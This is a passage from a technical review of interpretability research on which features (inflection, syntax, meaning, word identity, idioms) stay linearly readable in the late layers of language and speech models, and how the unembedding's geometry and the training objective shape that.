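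Two other results support them better. The probe tended to rank the two classes the wrong way round in early layers, and most probe weights changed sign around layer 22. These results suggest that the four summaries relate to word order differently in late layers, but they don't show that the model has turned one order into the other.

### Tense, word class, syntax and meaning

Tense and aspect (whether an action is complete, ongoing or repeated) are much easier to read. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) probed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 281 test sentences. The reported F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was above 0.90 at the input embeddings and reached 1.0 for tense and 0.98 for aspect at the best layers.

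Tense and aspect also affect what the models write. Klerings and colleagues added a tense's direction to the residual stream and got the tense they wanted in 94% to 96% of freely generated sentences. For aspect, they succeeded in 66% of sentences in Llama and 51% in Qwen. But tense and aspect, like inflection in general, are plainly marked in the text and also useful for predicting the next token, so finding them in late layers would not favour either explanation.

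These scores come from probes on states summed over the whole sentence. Probes that used only the last token did slightly worse, and they did well only in the earlier middle layers. At that token, the model predicts how the next sentence starts, and tense is probably less useful for that than for predicting the next word in the middle of "has been driving".

*The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues, 2026) compared function words such as "the" and "of" with content words such as nouns and verbs, using 539 documents and four models. The study estimated the intrinsic dimension of each word class, which is roughly the number of independent ways the model's internal states for those words vary. This dimension peaked earlier for function words than for content words, and it also fell sooner. By the last layers, the two classes had become more alike.

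Word class may still be easy to read there, since two groups can have the same dimension and be far apart. A classifier told function words from content words with 87.8% accuracy, against 59.3% with shuffled inputs, but it used measurements from all layers of all four models. Vallisa and colleagues write that the last layer of a decoder (a model that predicts the next token) encodes the upcoming token, not the current one. This claim is close to the hypothesis, but they offer it to explain their choice of comparison and do not test it.

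Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, compared syntax with meaning in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They collected about 2,000 short sentences such as "We must carefully observe the rules". Each had a partner with the same sequence of word classes ("We can barely see the stars") and a paraphrase ("The rules must be followed with care"). They then asked whether sentences that are neighbours in the model's states have partners that are also neighbours:

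$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\left(\sum_{r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij} + \sum_{r^B_{ij}=1} r^A_{ij}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of sentences, $A$ is the set of original sentences and $B$ is the set of their partners. The rank $r^A_{ij}$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is the closest to sentence $j$ in set $A$, 2 if second closest, and so on. The measure is 1 if nearest neighbours always match and about 0 if the sets are unrelated. With 2,000 sentences, a similarity of 0.7 means a nearest neighbour in one set ranks about 300th in the other on average, compared with about 1,000th by chance.

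When Acevedo and colleagues joined the states of the last six tokens end to end, the similarity for syntax was above 0.7 at every layer. For paraphrases, it was low in the early layers, high in the middle and did not clearly fall until the last layer. Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B gave broadly similar results, although the similarity for meaning peaked earlier in Gemma and then dipped.

The late drop for meaning occurs where the argument about the last layer predicts. A sentence and its paraphrase may end on different words, such as "rules" and "care", and so have different continuations, whereas sentences with the same syntax end on the same class of word. But salience would explain this contrast equally well, because sentences with the same syntax already resemble each other at the input, while paraphrases do not.

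### Changing what the model has to predict

None of these comparisons changed how useful a feature was for the model's predictions. Training a model to predict something else is one way to change that. Encoders such as BERT learn to fill in hidden words, so the last layer at each position is used to identify the word at that position rather than the next word. If the training objective affects which features last, features of the current word should last longer in encoders than in decoders.

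Tikhomirova and Wulff found that selectivity for their features fell more in the late layers of decoders than in those of encoders. The last fifth of the network contained 7.41% of the features' best layers in the five encoders and only 0.86% in the five decoders, compared with 20% if the best layers were spread evenly. Average selectivity in this part of the network was below the best layer's by 0.054 in encoders and 0.070 in decoders.

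The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure. By raw $R^2$, without subtracting the score for shuffled ratings, the last fifth contained 29.66% of the best layers in encoders and 0.52% in decoders, and the encoders' best layers did not tend to be early ones. Because the shuffled scores are negative, subtracting them raises a layer's score, and raises it more where probes overfit more. This increase was probably smaller in the encoders' late layers.

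However, the encoders are also much smaller, with 304 to 570 million parameters compared with 14 to 32 billion for the decoders. Encoders also read the words on both sides of a token, and two of the five encoders, BGE-M3 and Jina-v3, are built to produce text embeddings. The lexeme results also don't fit a simple contrast between encoders and decoders, since word identity fades in BERT and DeBERTa too.

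Speech models provide a better-controlled test. Two of them, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, learn from audio by predicting labels for hidden stretches of sound. Information about words and phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) drops sharply in the final layers of wav2vec 2.0 but not in those of HuBERT. The models differ in both their loss and the labels they predict, and many researchers had suspected that the loss caused the drop.

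Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, separated the two by training 12-layer HuBERT models with each kind of loss and two kinds of label, using the same 960 hours of English audiobooks. In the first round of training, the labels were clusters of acoustic measurements. In the second, a new model was trained to predict clusters of the first model's layer-6 states, which already carried a good deal of information about words.

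Canonical correlation analysis measured what each layer held. It finds weighted sums of a state's numbers that correlate as strongly as possible with a feature such as the identity of the word. In the first-round models, the score for words peaked at about 0.60 in layers 6 and 7, then fell back almost to its starting level. In the second-round models, it peaked at about 0.66 in layer 9 and fell much less. The scores for phonemes differed in a similar way between the two rounds.

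The speaker's identity, by contrast, was easiest to detect in the final layers of the first-round models but became harder to detect there in the second round. The type of loss made no comparable difference to any of the three. Training wav2vec 2.0 for as long as both rounds combined did not change its pattern, so the extra training time was not the cause. In a third round, the final layers held still more information about words and less about speakers.

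This is strong evidence that what a model must predict determines what its last layer keeps. The architecture and the audio were the same, so neither salience nor carry-through can explain the reversal between words and speakers. The second-round models were likely to keep information about words, because their labels came from states that carried it. More tellingly, the first-round models had this information in their middle layers but had largely lost it, at least in linear form, by the last layer, despite their residual connections.

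*Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) found similar results in models trained on Dutch. Final layers lost linguistic structure when the training labels were acoustic, and second-round HuBERT kept more of it. But features more abstract than word form still declined in the last layer of second-round HuBERT.

This may explain an apparent conflict with the results of He, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations*. They converted 116,300 pairs of sentences, such as "A spotlight worries Jason" and "A spotlight worry Jason", to audio and trained probes to identify the acceptable sentence. In models trained on audio alone, including HuBERT, accuracy peaked in the middle layers and fell sharply in the final ones. A sentence's acceptability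 is a more abstract feature than the identity of a spoken word, and it may help less with predicting the label of a short stretch of sound.

He and colleagues found that late layers kept their accuracy or improved in the encoders of speech-recognition systems and of language models that take audio input. Training these models involves producing text. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) similarly found that information about words increases through to the deepest layer of Whisper, which learns from transcripts. It also compared ordinary HuBERT with a version trained with images, which relate more to words than to individual sounds. The final layers of the image-trained version lost much more information about phonemes but less about words.

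The same effect appears within a single model. According to the 2022 review *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning*, fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 to transcribe speech mainly changes its last two layers, which then carry more information about words.

Speech models use context from before and after each sound, and most of them are trained to predict labels for hidden sounds. The results therefore support the general principle that the last layer keeps the information needed for the model's output, but not the specific claim about next tokens.

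### When models with the same objective disagree

The training objective doesn't seem to fully determine which features last, because two models trained to predict the next token differ in whether they keep information about idioms. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes could distinguish idioms such as "bite the bullet" from ordinary sentences such as "the dog is outside". In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy rose through the early layers and reached 0.975 between layers 12 and 16, the last. In Gemma-3-1B, accuracy was highest at the input, at 0.85, and fell to near chance by the last layer.

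These figures come from 40 sentences, 20 of each kind, so an accuracy of 0.975 means 39 correct answers and 0.85 means 34. Guessing would usually give between 0.35 and 0.65, so small changes from layer to layer mean little. The difference between the two last layers is too large to be chance variation, but it may have causes other than the loss of a feature.

One possible explanation for the fall in Gemma is the choice of data for the probe. With 40 sentences and 2,048 numbers per state, a linear boundary can separate almost any two groups, so Bollepally and colleagues kept only 15 numbers at each layer. They chose the ones that contributed most to the main directions of variation among the sentences. This left out more than 98% of each state in both models, and numbers that vary a lot may not be the ones that distinguish idioms. The method often selected the same few numbers at different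 layers in Llama, but its selection kept changing in Gemma.

The sentences also differ in grammar. "Bite the bullet" is a verb phrase without a subject, while "the dog is outside" is a full statement. Gemma's score was 0.85 at the input, where the states contain no information about how words combine, so vocabulary alone is enough to distinguish the sentences fairly well. The probes may therefore have detected differences in wording at later layers too, and we can't tell from this study whether either model represents idioms.

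In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens trained probes to identify 16 kinds of task in prompts, such as logical reasoning and spatial navigation, using four instruction-tuned models. Accuracy dropped in the late layers of Mistral-7B, but the late layers of the other three models behaved differently. The study used only 215 prompts, about 13 per category.

The order in which the categories became readable also depended on how Bouwens scaled the states. The order under the default method had a rank correlation of only 0.287 with the order when the probes used raw states, and 0.101 with the order when every state was rescaled to the same length, where 1 would mean identical orders. Bouwens therefore claims only broad trends.

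The table includes these results alongside the others. Scores are not comparable between studies because the studies used different probes and combined tokens in different ways.

| Study | Feature | Models | Sample | Peak | Last layer | Usefulness measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Koevering and Field | Gendered style | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2,068 prompts | 0.988, layer 5 of 28 | Above 0.960 | Only as an effect on whole responses |
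| Van Koevering and Field | Gender of sign-off name | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2,068 prompts | 0.717, layer 5 of 28 | 0.61–0.68 in most later layers | Only as an effect on whole responses |
| Tikhomirova and Wulff | 58 features of words | 5 encoders, 5 decoders | 4,000 words per probe | Varies, never the last layer | Last fifth averages 0.054 (encoders) or 0.070 (decoders) below peak | No |
| Zacharopoulos and colleagues | Greek word order | Llama-Krikri-8B, two variants | 128 sentences, 1,024 in a check | Middle layers | Near chance | No |
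| Klerings and colleagues | Tense and aspect | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 281 test sentences | F1 of 1.0 (tense) and 0.98 (aspect) | Plotted only | No, but steering changed the output |
| Vallisa and colleagues | Function and content words | 2 encoders, 2 decoders | 539 documents | Dimension peaks earlier for function words | Classes become more alike | No |
| Acevedo and colleagues | Syntax | DeepSeek-V3 | About 2,000 pairs | Above 0.7 throughout | Above 0.7 | No |
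| Acevedo and colleagues | Meaning | DeepSeek-V3 | About 2,000 pairs | Middle layers | Clear drop | No |
| Huo and Dunbar | Words in speech, acoustic labels | First-round HuBERT | Up to 7,500 spoken words | About 0.60, layers 6–7 of 12 | Near starting level | No, but varied through the labels |
| Huo and Dunbar | Words in speech, learned labels | Second-round HuBERT | Up to 7,500 spoken words | About 0.66, layer 9 of 12 | Much smaller fall | No, but varied through the labels |
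| He and colleagues | 71 contrasts in grammar and meaning | 16 speech models | 116,300 pairs | Middle layers when trained on audio alone | Sharp fall with audio alone, steady or better with text | No |
| Bollepally and colleagues | Idioms | Llama-3.2-1B | 40 sentences | 0.975, layers 12–16 of 16 | About 0.975 | No |
| Bollepally and colleagues | Idioms | Gemma-3-1B | 40 sentences | 0.85, input | Near chance | No |
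| Bouwens | 16 task categories | 4 instruction-tuned models | 215 prompts | Varies by category | Late drop in Mistral-7B | No |

### Can usefulness explain differences between models?

If better experiments confirmed the difference between Llama and Gemma, it would be a problem for any account based on usefulness alone. Raw usefulness, the mutual information between a feature and the next token, is a property of the text, not of the model. Llama and Gemma both learn to predict largely similar English, in which idioms are equally informative for both models. If usefulness alone decided which features last, a feature that survives in one model should survive in the other.

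A defender of the hypothesis can reply that it predicts how features rank within a model, not how much each model keeps overall. For example, one model might retain 0.9 of a useful feature and 0.7 of a useless one, while another retains 0.6 and 0.4. The useless feature lasts better in the first model than the useful one does in the second, yet usefulness makes the same difference in both. In the regression, each model would have its own intercept $\alpha$ and the same positive $\beta$. Results for a single feature in two models therefore cannot refute the hypothesis. Two equally salient features could refute it if the more useful one lasted better than the other in one model and worse in another.

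This reply fits what Tikhomirova and Wulff found when they compared the order of all 58 features across models. They calculated each feature's average depth, giving more weight to layers where the feature was easier to read. When they averaged states over natural sentences, the rank correlation was above 0.30 for every pair of models and above 0.70 for some pairs of the same type (two encoders or two decoders). The agreement remained when they left out word frequency and the variety of contexts in which a word appears.

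Something the models share must therefore influence the order. It could be how useful each feature is for prediction, but the models also process the same words, so each feature may be about as salient in one model as in another. Average depth also doesn't measure retention, since a feature can peak late and still drop at the last layer. Many of the 58 features overlap, so the agreement is based on fewer than 58 independent comparisons.

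The defender could instead define a feature's usefulness by how much worse a model predicts text without it, which can differ between models. If recognizing idioms improves Llama's predictions but not Gemma's, the feature is useful only to Llama. But this definition risks explaining any result after the fact. Testing it would require measuring how much recognizing idioms improves each model's predictions, without looking at its late layers, and then predicting which model keeps the feature.

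## How the unembedding shapes what a probe can read

Which features last may depend on the unembedding as well as on their usefulness. The unembedding has one vector for each token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the normalized last state. A feature might therefore stay readable with a linear probe because it lies along directions in which the token vectors differ, whether or not it improves the prediction.

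Inflection may be a feature that the unembedding makes easier for a probe to read. English has thousands of token pairs that differ only in number or tense, such as "is" and "are" or "talks" and "talked". If the unembedding vectors in each pair differ in roughly the same way, the unembedding has a shared direction for number and another for tense. Late layers would often write along these directions as they raise some logits and lower others, and a probe for the current word's inflection could detect this. Word identity has no such shared direction, because the difference between "walk" and "stroll" recurs in few other pairs.

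After "She walked", the next word is probably something like "to", "home" or "away", and these would be about as likely after "She walks". The past tense may raise the logits of past-tense verbs such as "talked" and lower those of present-tense verbs such as "talks". None of these verbs is likely to come next, so tense barely affects the prediction, but a probe could still read it from the state. In that case, the arrangement of the token vectors would have preserved a feature that does little to help predict the next token.

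The evidence for shared directions is indirect. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, found that variants of a word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", cluster together in the input embeddings. They could do so without every plural differing from its singular in the same direction. The clusters also may not carry over to the unembedding, because Guha found that a token's input and output vectors are largely orthogonal in models with separate matrices for each. A direct check would need only a model's weights and a list of word pairs.

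### Recovering the last state from the logits

Write $u$ for the normalized final state, a vector of $d$ numbers, and $\ell$ for the logits, one for each of the $V$ tokens. The vocabulary is much larger than the state, so $\ell = W_U u$ provides far more equations than unknowns. Suppose that $W_U$ has full column rank, which means that any change to $u$ changes at least one logit. Then only one state fits a given set of logits:

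$$u = (W_U^\top W_U)^{-1} W_U^\top \ell$$

For example, suppose the state has two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens, "is", "are" and "the", with unembedding vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The state (2, 3) gives logits of 2, 3 and 5. The first two logits are the state's two numbers, so the third adds no information. If all three vectors were multiples of (1, 1), the unembedding matrix would not have full column rank, and the logits would determine only the sum of the state's two numbers.

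A linear probe computes a weighted sum $c^\top u$ of the numbers in the state. Substituting the formula for $u$ gives

$$c^\top u = a^\top \ell, \qquad a = W_U (W_U^\top W_U)^{-1} c$$

so every linear probe of the normalized final state is also a linear probe of the logits. The matrix that recovers the state is the pseudoinverse of the unembedding. *Rethinking Weight Tying* (2026) uses it to give each token in the vocabulary a position in the same space as the states.

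The probabilities carry almost the same information as the logits. The softmax ignores any amount added equally to all logits but preserves the differences between them. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) proved in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* that the log-probabilities, measured relative to that of one reference token, are a linear function of the state. In principle, $d + 1$ probabilities are enough to recover the state, which for Llama 3.1 8B means the probabilities of 4,097 of its 128,256 tokens. This requires the other $d$ tokens' unembedding vectors to be linearly independent after the reference token's vector is subtracted from each, so in practice the researchers used about 100 extra tokens.

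Real unembeddings are close to full column rank. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) analysed ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Only the two Qwen models had directions that barely affect the logits, with two of 4,096 in Qwen3-8B and three of 2,048 in Qwen3-1.7B. In those directions, the learned weights of the final normalization shrink the state almost to zero. A probe placed before these weights could read information there that barely affects the logits.

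If a probe on the last layer is in effect a probe of the logits, any feature it can read can also be read from the logits. This helps explain how Fedzechkina and colleagues could recover a sphere's size from the logits. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), GPT-2 meets all the conditions of Nikolaou and colleagues' injectivity theorem, so its logits at all positions together may even identify the whole text, unless normalization makes two states identical. So the important difference between features is how much they change the logits of the likely next tokens.

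For some features, usefulness alone guarantees that a probe can read them. If $w_{\text{are}}$ and $w_{\text{is}}$ are the output vectors of the two verbs, then

$$\log\frac{p(\text{are})}{p(\text{is})} = (w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}})^\top u$$

In the earlier example, where the verb matches the subject's number 90% of the time, an accurate model gives "are" over "is" log-odds of about 2.2 after a plural subject and −2.2 after a singular one. The vector $w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$ is therefore a linear probe for number that needs no training. This is true for any arrangement of the token vectors that lets the model make the right prediction.

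The guarantee covers only features that push the same tokens in the same direction in every context. In the bit stream from Shai and colleagues, the first bit is essential for predicting the third, but whether it favours 1 or 0 depends on the second. The last state only has to encode whether the two bits differ, which is not enough for a probe to recover the first bit. A feature can therefore have high added usefulness and still be unreadable at the last layer.

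### How far a feature moves the probable tokens

The unembedding amplifies some directions of the last state more than others. Its singular value decomposition sorts these directions by amplification. A step of length 1 along the singular direction $v_i$ moves the logits by a total length of $\sigma_i$, its singular value. Amplification is not a good guide to usefulness, however, so we can't assume that features in the weakly amplified directions are useless for prediction.

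Xu's paper, in its version of November 4, 2026, tests this idea with two measures of a change to the last state. The logit distance is the squared length of the change in the logits, after subtracting their average change. The prediction change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities. If $\delta\ell_t$ is the change in token $t$'s logit and $p_t$ its probability, both can be written as sums over pairs of tokens:

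$$\text{logit distance} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t<t'} (\delta\ell_t - \delta\ell_{t'})^2$$

$$\text{prediction change} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t<t'} p_t\, p_{t'}\,(\delta\ell_t - \delta\ell_{t'})^2$$

The approximation holds for small changes. The logit distance weights every pair of tokens equally, so nearly all of its weight falls on pairs that include an improbable token. The prediction change puts almost all of its weight on pairs where both tokens are probable.

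In Xu's example, "She poured the milk into the" is followed by either "cup" or "glass", each with a probability of, say, 50%. Raising both logits by the same amount doesn't change the split between them. Raising "cup" by 0.2 and lowering "glass" by 0.2 makes the split about 60/40, with a logit distance of 0.08 and a prediction change of 0.02. The same adjustment to two improbable tokens also has a logit distance of 0.08 but barely changes the prediction.

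Xu applied these measures to seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen3 models, dividing the singular directions into 20 equal bands from the most to the least amplified. For each of 1,024 web documents, Xu took the state at the 128th token and replaced its component in one band with the average from other documents. For comparison, Xu made changes of the same length in random sets of directions.

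In all ten models, changing the least amplified band moved the logits less than the random changes did. But it altered the prediction several times as much (3.5 times in Qwen3-8B, for example) and increased the loss several times as much. It replaced the most probable token in 25% to 48% of documents, compared with 10% to 29% for the random changes. A direction with low amplification can therefore still be useful.

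This happens because the leading candidates for the next word often differ along these directions, even though the vocabulary as a whole varies little along them. A random 5% of the directions would contain about 5% of the difference between the vectors of the two leading candidates. The least amplified band contained several times that. For two tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, it contained less than 5% of the difference.

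Xu also exchanged components between pairs of documents in which the donor's most probable token was the recipient's second choice. In nine of the ten models, replacing the recipient's component in the least amplified band with the donor's typically closed 15% to 54% of the gap between the two documents' log-odds for these tokens, beyond what a random replacement closed. The result for the tenth, Qwen3-8B, was too uncertain to count.

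In a typical document, changing the least amplified band raised the loss no more than a random change did. A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss, and the effect was larger where the top two candidates for the next token differed more within the band. A feature that is of little use on average can therefore still have a large effect at a few positions.

These results count against the simplest geometric explanation, that strongly amplified features last. If it were true, late states would vary mostly along the strongly amplified directions. But shortly before the final state, the least amplified band had 1.5 to 6.6 times its share of the variance, and the most amplified band had 1.3 to 3.4 times its share. The strongly amplified directions do matter for prediction. In nine of the ten models, removing the most amplified band raised the loss at least as much as removing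 the least amplified band, but it did so through a large change in the logits.

A more careful geometric explanation still stands, in which features last if they line up with differences between plausible tokens. One of Xu's minor findings is that the top two candidates differed only in capitalization, a leading space or inflection in just 126 of 10,240 cases. Inflection could still matter often to the prediction, because a model that has already used the subject's number to rule out "is" will not have "is" and "are" as its top two candidates. The small-change formula would also miss this effect, because it gives little weight to a token that is already improbable. The right test is to remove the feature completely and measure the exact change in the prediction, which would include any rise in the probability of the wrong verb forms.

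### Working at right angles to the output

Xu's measurements cover only the final state. In earlier layers, most of a state's contents do not align with the model's eventual output, which is why the logit lens shows little there. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) argues that this arrangement has a function. Its experiments used 12-layer models with 125 million parameters, trained from nine random seeds, five of which produced usable models.

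Oskin converted what each block writes into logits and measured the angle between those logits and the model's final ones. An angle of 0° means the block's output supports the final prediction, and 90° means the two sets of logits are unrelated. The angle for attention blocks was between 75° and 96° in every layer. For feed-forward blocks, it stayed near 85° until the last four layers, then fell to about 55°.

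To test whether the angle matters, Oskin rotated the vectors that attention heads copy between positions (their values) towards the output. Rotating them by 10° raised the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size, and rotating them by 20° raised it 84 times as much. When each position kept its own rotated values instead of mixing them with those of other positions, the ratios fell to 1.05 and 1.14. Oskin's explanation is that attention averages values from many positions, so if the values contained predictions, averaging would blur each position's prediction with its neighbours'.

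The rotation result is good evidence that these models benefit from keeping attention's mixing away from the output. But content at 90° can still affect the logits, contrary to Oskin's claim that it is invisible to the unembedding. With full column rank, every change to the state changes some logits, and a change at 90° can even decide the prediction. Suppose "cup" and "glass" both have a logit of 15, and a write raises "cup" by 1 and lowers "glass" by 1. The dot product of these changes with the final logits is $15 - 15 = 0$, so the write is at exactly 90°, yet it shifts the relative probabilities of "cup" and "glass" from 50/50 to 88/12.

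Larger models show a similar separation between the answer and the rest of the state. In a LessWrong post, Guda reports that the output vector of the predicted token lies about 84° to 87° from the main directions in which states vary between prompts. Guda warns that a token only has to score higher than the others to be predicted, so the state need not lie close to that token's vector. In one experiment, about 70% of the way through the network, Guda scrambled the directions of greatest variance perpendicular to the predicted token's vector. On average, the text changed at the first or second generated token, compared with about the 23rd when Guda scrambled random directions. Part of this gap is expected, since scrambling the directions of greatest variance changes the state more.

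In Oskin's models, the final prediction also appeared late. Under the logit lens, it took the lead for good after an average of 9.2 layers, but for 39% of positions this happened only in the final layer. Late layers do more than rotate earlier content into line with the output. The best-fitting rotation explained only 38% of the change between layers 8 and 11, while the stream's length grew by a factor of 1.74. The last few feed-forward blocks wrote nearly all of the final prediction.

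This fits carry-through, because the late layers add the answer without having to remove the older content first. Oskin did not track individual features, so the experiment can't show which ones survive this last stage.

Lombardo and colleagues place the change at a similar depth in their eight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They divide each network into three phases, according to how quickly the part of the stream that their trained maps use shifts from layer to layer. On average, the phases take up 20%, 59% and 21% of the layers. The logit lens picked the model's eventual choice about 1% of the time in the early phase and 3% to 10% in the middle phase. By the middle phase, the trained maps were right about 56% of the time, so the stream already held much of the prediction in a form that the unembedding could not use.

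In the late phase, the logit lens reached 30% to 50%. The vectors that layers added to the residual stream grew up to ten times longer and, in seven of the eight models, spread over fewer directions. This geometry could explain why some features fade near the output. Features along those few directions stand out more, and the rest make up a smaller share of the state. The evidence is correlational, since Lombardo and colleagues did not intervene on the models.

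The late phase takes up a nearly constant number of layers, while the middle phase grows with the depth of the model, so most layers in a deep network represent information in a form that the unembedding can't decode directly. The unembedding therefore can't explain why a feature fades halfway through the network, as token identity does in several models.

### Direction and length

The final normalization removes the length of the last state before the unembedding. A probe on the raw residual stream can use it, but a probe on the normalized state or the logits cannot.

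Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, edited the length and direction of states separately in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used 144 prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from March is" and tried to change the model's answer. In roughly the last third of the layers, they could steer a model to another month by changing the direction of the last token's state while keeping its length. Changing only the length had no effect at any layer.

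Haim and McNamee also compared states from 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In the late layers, states separated by a smaller angle tended to give more similar predictions. Ordinary distance, which also depends on length, had no stable relationship with the predictions when the states came from different tokens. They conclude that the direction of a late state encodes the prediction, while its length carries other information about the token and its context.

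The conclusion about direction is convincing for these prompts, but part of it follows from the architecture. Haim and McNamee explain it with a formula in which a longer state makes the model more confident. The formula leaves out the final normalization, which removes the length before the unembedding reads the state, so changing only the length at the last layer could hardly have had any effect. In earlier layers, length can matter indirectly, because what later layers add changes the direction of a longer state less.

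The conclusion about length is weaker because it was inferred from the difference between the two kinds of distance, without training probes to read any feature from length. Probing the last state before and after normalization would test this more directly. A feature readable only before normalization would be a clear case of information that reaches the last layer but cannot affect the prediction. Otherwise, the two probes should perform similarly, although a penalty on large weights can favour one over the other.

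### Tied and untied embeddings

Some models use the same matrix for the input embedding and the unembedding, which is called weight tying. GPT-2, Gemma and the Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters do this, and so does Llama 3.2, according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026). Pythia, OLMo 2, DeepSeek-V3 and the larger Llama 3 and Qwen3 models use separate matrices.

Tying gives a model a particular reason to cancel the current token's embedding. Let $e_c$ be the vector of the current token, and suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of it remains in the normalized final state. This remainder adds

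$$\alpha\, e_c^\top e_j$$

to the logit of each token $j$. The increase is usually largest for the current token itself, because a vector is normally more similar to itself than to others. Suppose every token vector has length 2, different tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.1, and the whole embedding remains, so $\alpha = 1$. The current token gains 4 logits and the others gain 0.4. This multiplies the odds of repeating the current word by about 37, relative to any other word. Since words seldom follow themselves, training should teach the model to cancel the remainder or offset its effect.

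With separate matrices, the remainder adds $\alpha\, w_j^\top e_c$ instead, where $w_j$ is token $j$'s output vector. Guha found that a token's input and output vectors are largely orthogonal, so the remainder does little to favour repetition. It may even help prediction by raising the logits of tokens that often come next, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Word identity might therefore fade more in tied models, but tying can't be the main reason it fades. In Li and Subramani's results, it also fades in Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B, which have separate matrices, and in BERT, which ties its matrices but whose training does little to discourage predicting the current word. A tied model can also stop predicting repetition without losing the current word's identity, by storing that identity along other directions. Its logits would still depend on the current word, but in a pattern that doesn't single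 it out as the next one.

The tied matrix resembles an unembedding more than an input embedding. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. After the best linear alignment, the tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 to the untied version's output matrix and 0.525 to its input matrix. This is probably because the gradient from the output layer dominates updates to the shared matrix early in training. Increasing the gradient from the input side reduced the resemblance to an output matrix, which supports this explanation.

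Tying the input embedding to the unembedding complicates the measurement of salience, which relies on the input embedding. In a tied model, the same matrix determines both how plainly a token shows a feature and how the output vectors differ along it. A regression across features could not easily separate the effect of salience from that of the unembedding. A test of the hypothesis should therefore use models with separate matrices, or compare tied and untied models such as the two versions of OLMo-1B, though those versions also differ in their training data.

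### Telling geometry from usefulness

To compare the explanations, we need to measure how well each feature aligns with the unembedding. One option is to take the average difference between final states with and without the feature, then calculate how much a step of fixed length in that direction changes the logits. This alignment could be a third predictor of retention, alongside usefulness and salience. Xu's results suggest that alignment and usefulness differ enough for us to separate them, at least along the least amplified directions.

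The table gives the predictions of two simple accounts for cases that should distinguish them particularly well. In the first account, only a feature's usefulness for predicting the next token matters, and in the second, only its alignment with the token vectors does.

| Case | If usefulness decides | If alignment decides |
|---|---|---|
| One feature at positions where it does and doesn't help predict the next token | Easier to read where it helps | Equally easy to read |
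| A feature that moves many improbable tokens but few probable ones | Fades | Lasts |
| A feature that decides between a few probable tokens but barely moves the other logits | Lasts | Fades |
| Two models that predict equally well but arrange their token vectors differently | Features rank in the same order | The order can change |

Comparing positions is the most practical of these tests because it needs no new models. If the grammatical number of "dogs" were easier to read at "tree" than at the second "the" in "The dogs near the tree", the unembedding's arrangement could not explain the difference, because the unembedding is the same at every position. Finding no difference would be less conclusive because of circuit sharing.

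Oskin's experiments suggest how to make models that predict about equally well but have different internal geometry. In some training runs, a penalty pushed every layer's decoded logits to point the same way as the final ones. The six usable models had an average perplexity of 19.5, compared with 19.2 for ordinary training, but their states lay about 13° from the output, compared with about 75° for the middle layers of ordinary models. Oddly, the angle was small because the feed-forward and attention blocks wrote huge contributions that nearly cancelled. Both groups learned from the same text, so every feature has the same raw usefulness in each, and any difference in which features last would have to come from the geometry.

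In ordinary models, geometry and usefulness are often parts of the same explanation, because next-token prediction also trains the unembedding. Lopardo and colleagues found that in the untied OLMo-1B, the output matrix moved much further from its starting values than the input matrix. After 20,000 steps, the output matrix had a similarity of 0.56 to its starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input matrix. If "is" and "are" have different output vectors, that is because the model has to choose between them, and the subject's grammatical number helps it choose. So if grammatical number lasts because it lines up with the difference between those vectors, that alignment is how its usefulness makes it readable.

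The least amplified directions may have a similar origin. Xu cites theoretical work on simplified models, in which the weights that rule out implausible tokens keep growing during training while those that set the odds between plausible tokens stay finite. Choices between plausible tokens, such as "cup" and "glass", would then lie in weakly amplified directions. Xu's data fit this prediction, but they don't show that the strongly amplified directions rule out implausible tokens.

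Freezing the unembedding at random values while training the rest of the model would separate the two explanations more cleanly. The token vectors would have no shared direction for number or tense. The model would still have to favour "are" after a plural subject, so $w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$ would still work as a probe for number. But the model could no longer use a single shared direction to raise the logits of all past-tense verbs after "walked". If number lasted in such a model and tense faded, usefulness would better explain why number lasts in ordinary models, and the shared direction would better explain why tense does.

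## Whether the model uses what survives

A feature can help predict text and be readable with a probe without the model relying on it. In the study of gendered style, for example, probes could detect the gender of a sign-off name, but the name barely affected the responses. To find out what a model uses, researchers change its internal states and check whether the predictions change.

### Removing, swapping and steering

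Suppose a probe for grammatical number has found a direction $w$ of length 1. The component of a state $h$ along this direction is $w^\top h$, and subtracting it removes what the probe reads:

$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w$$

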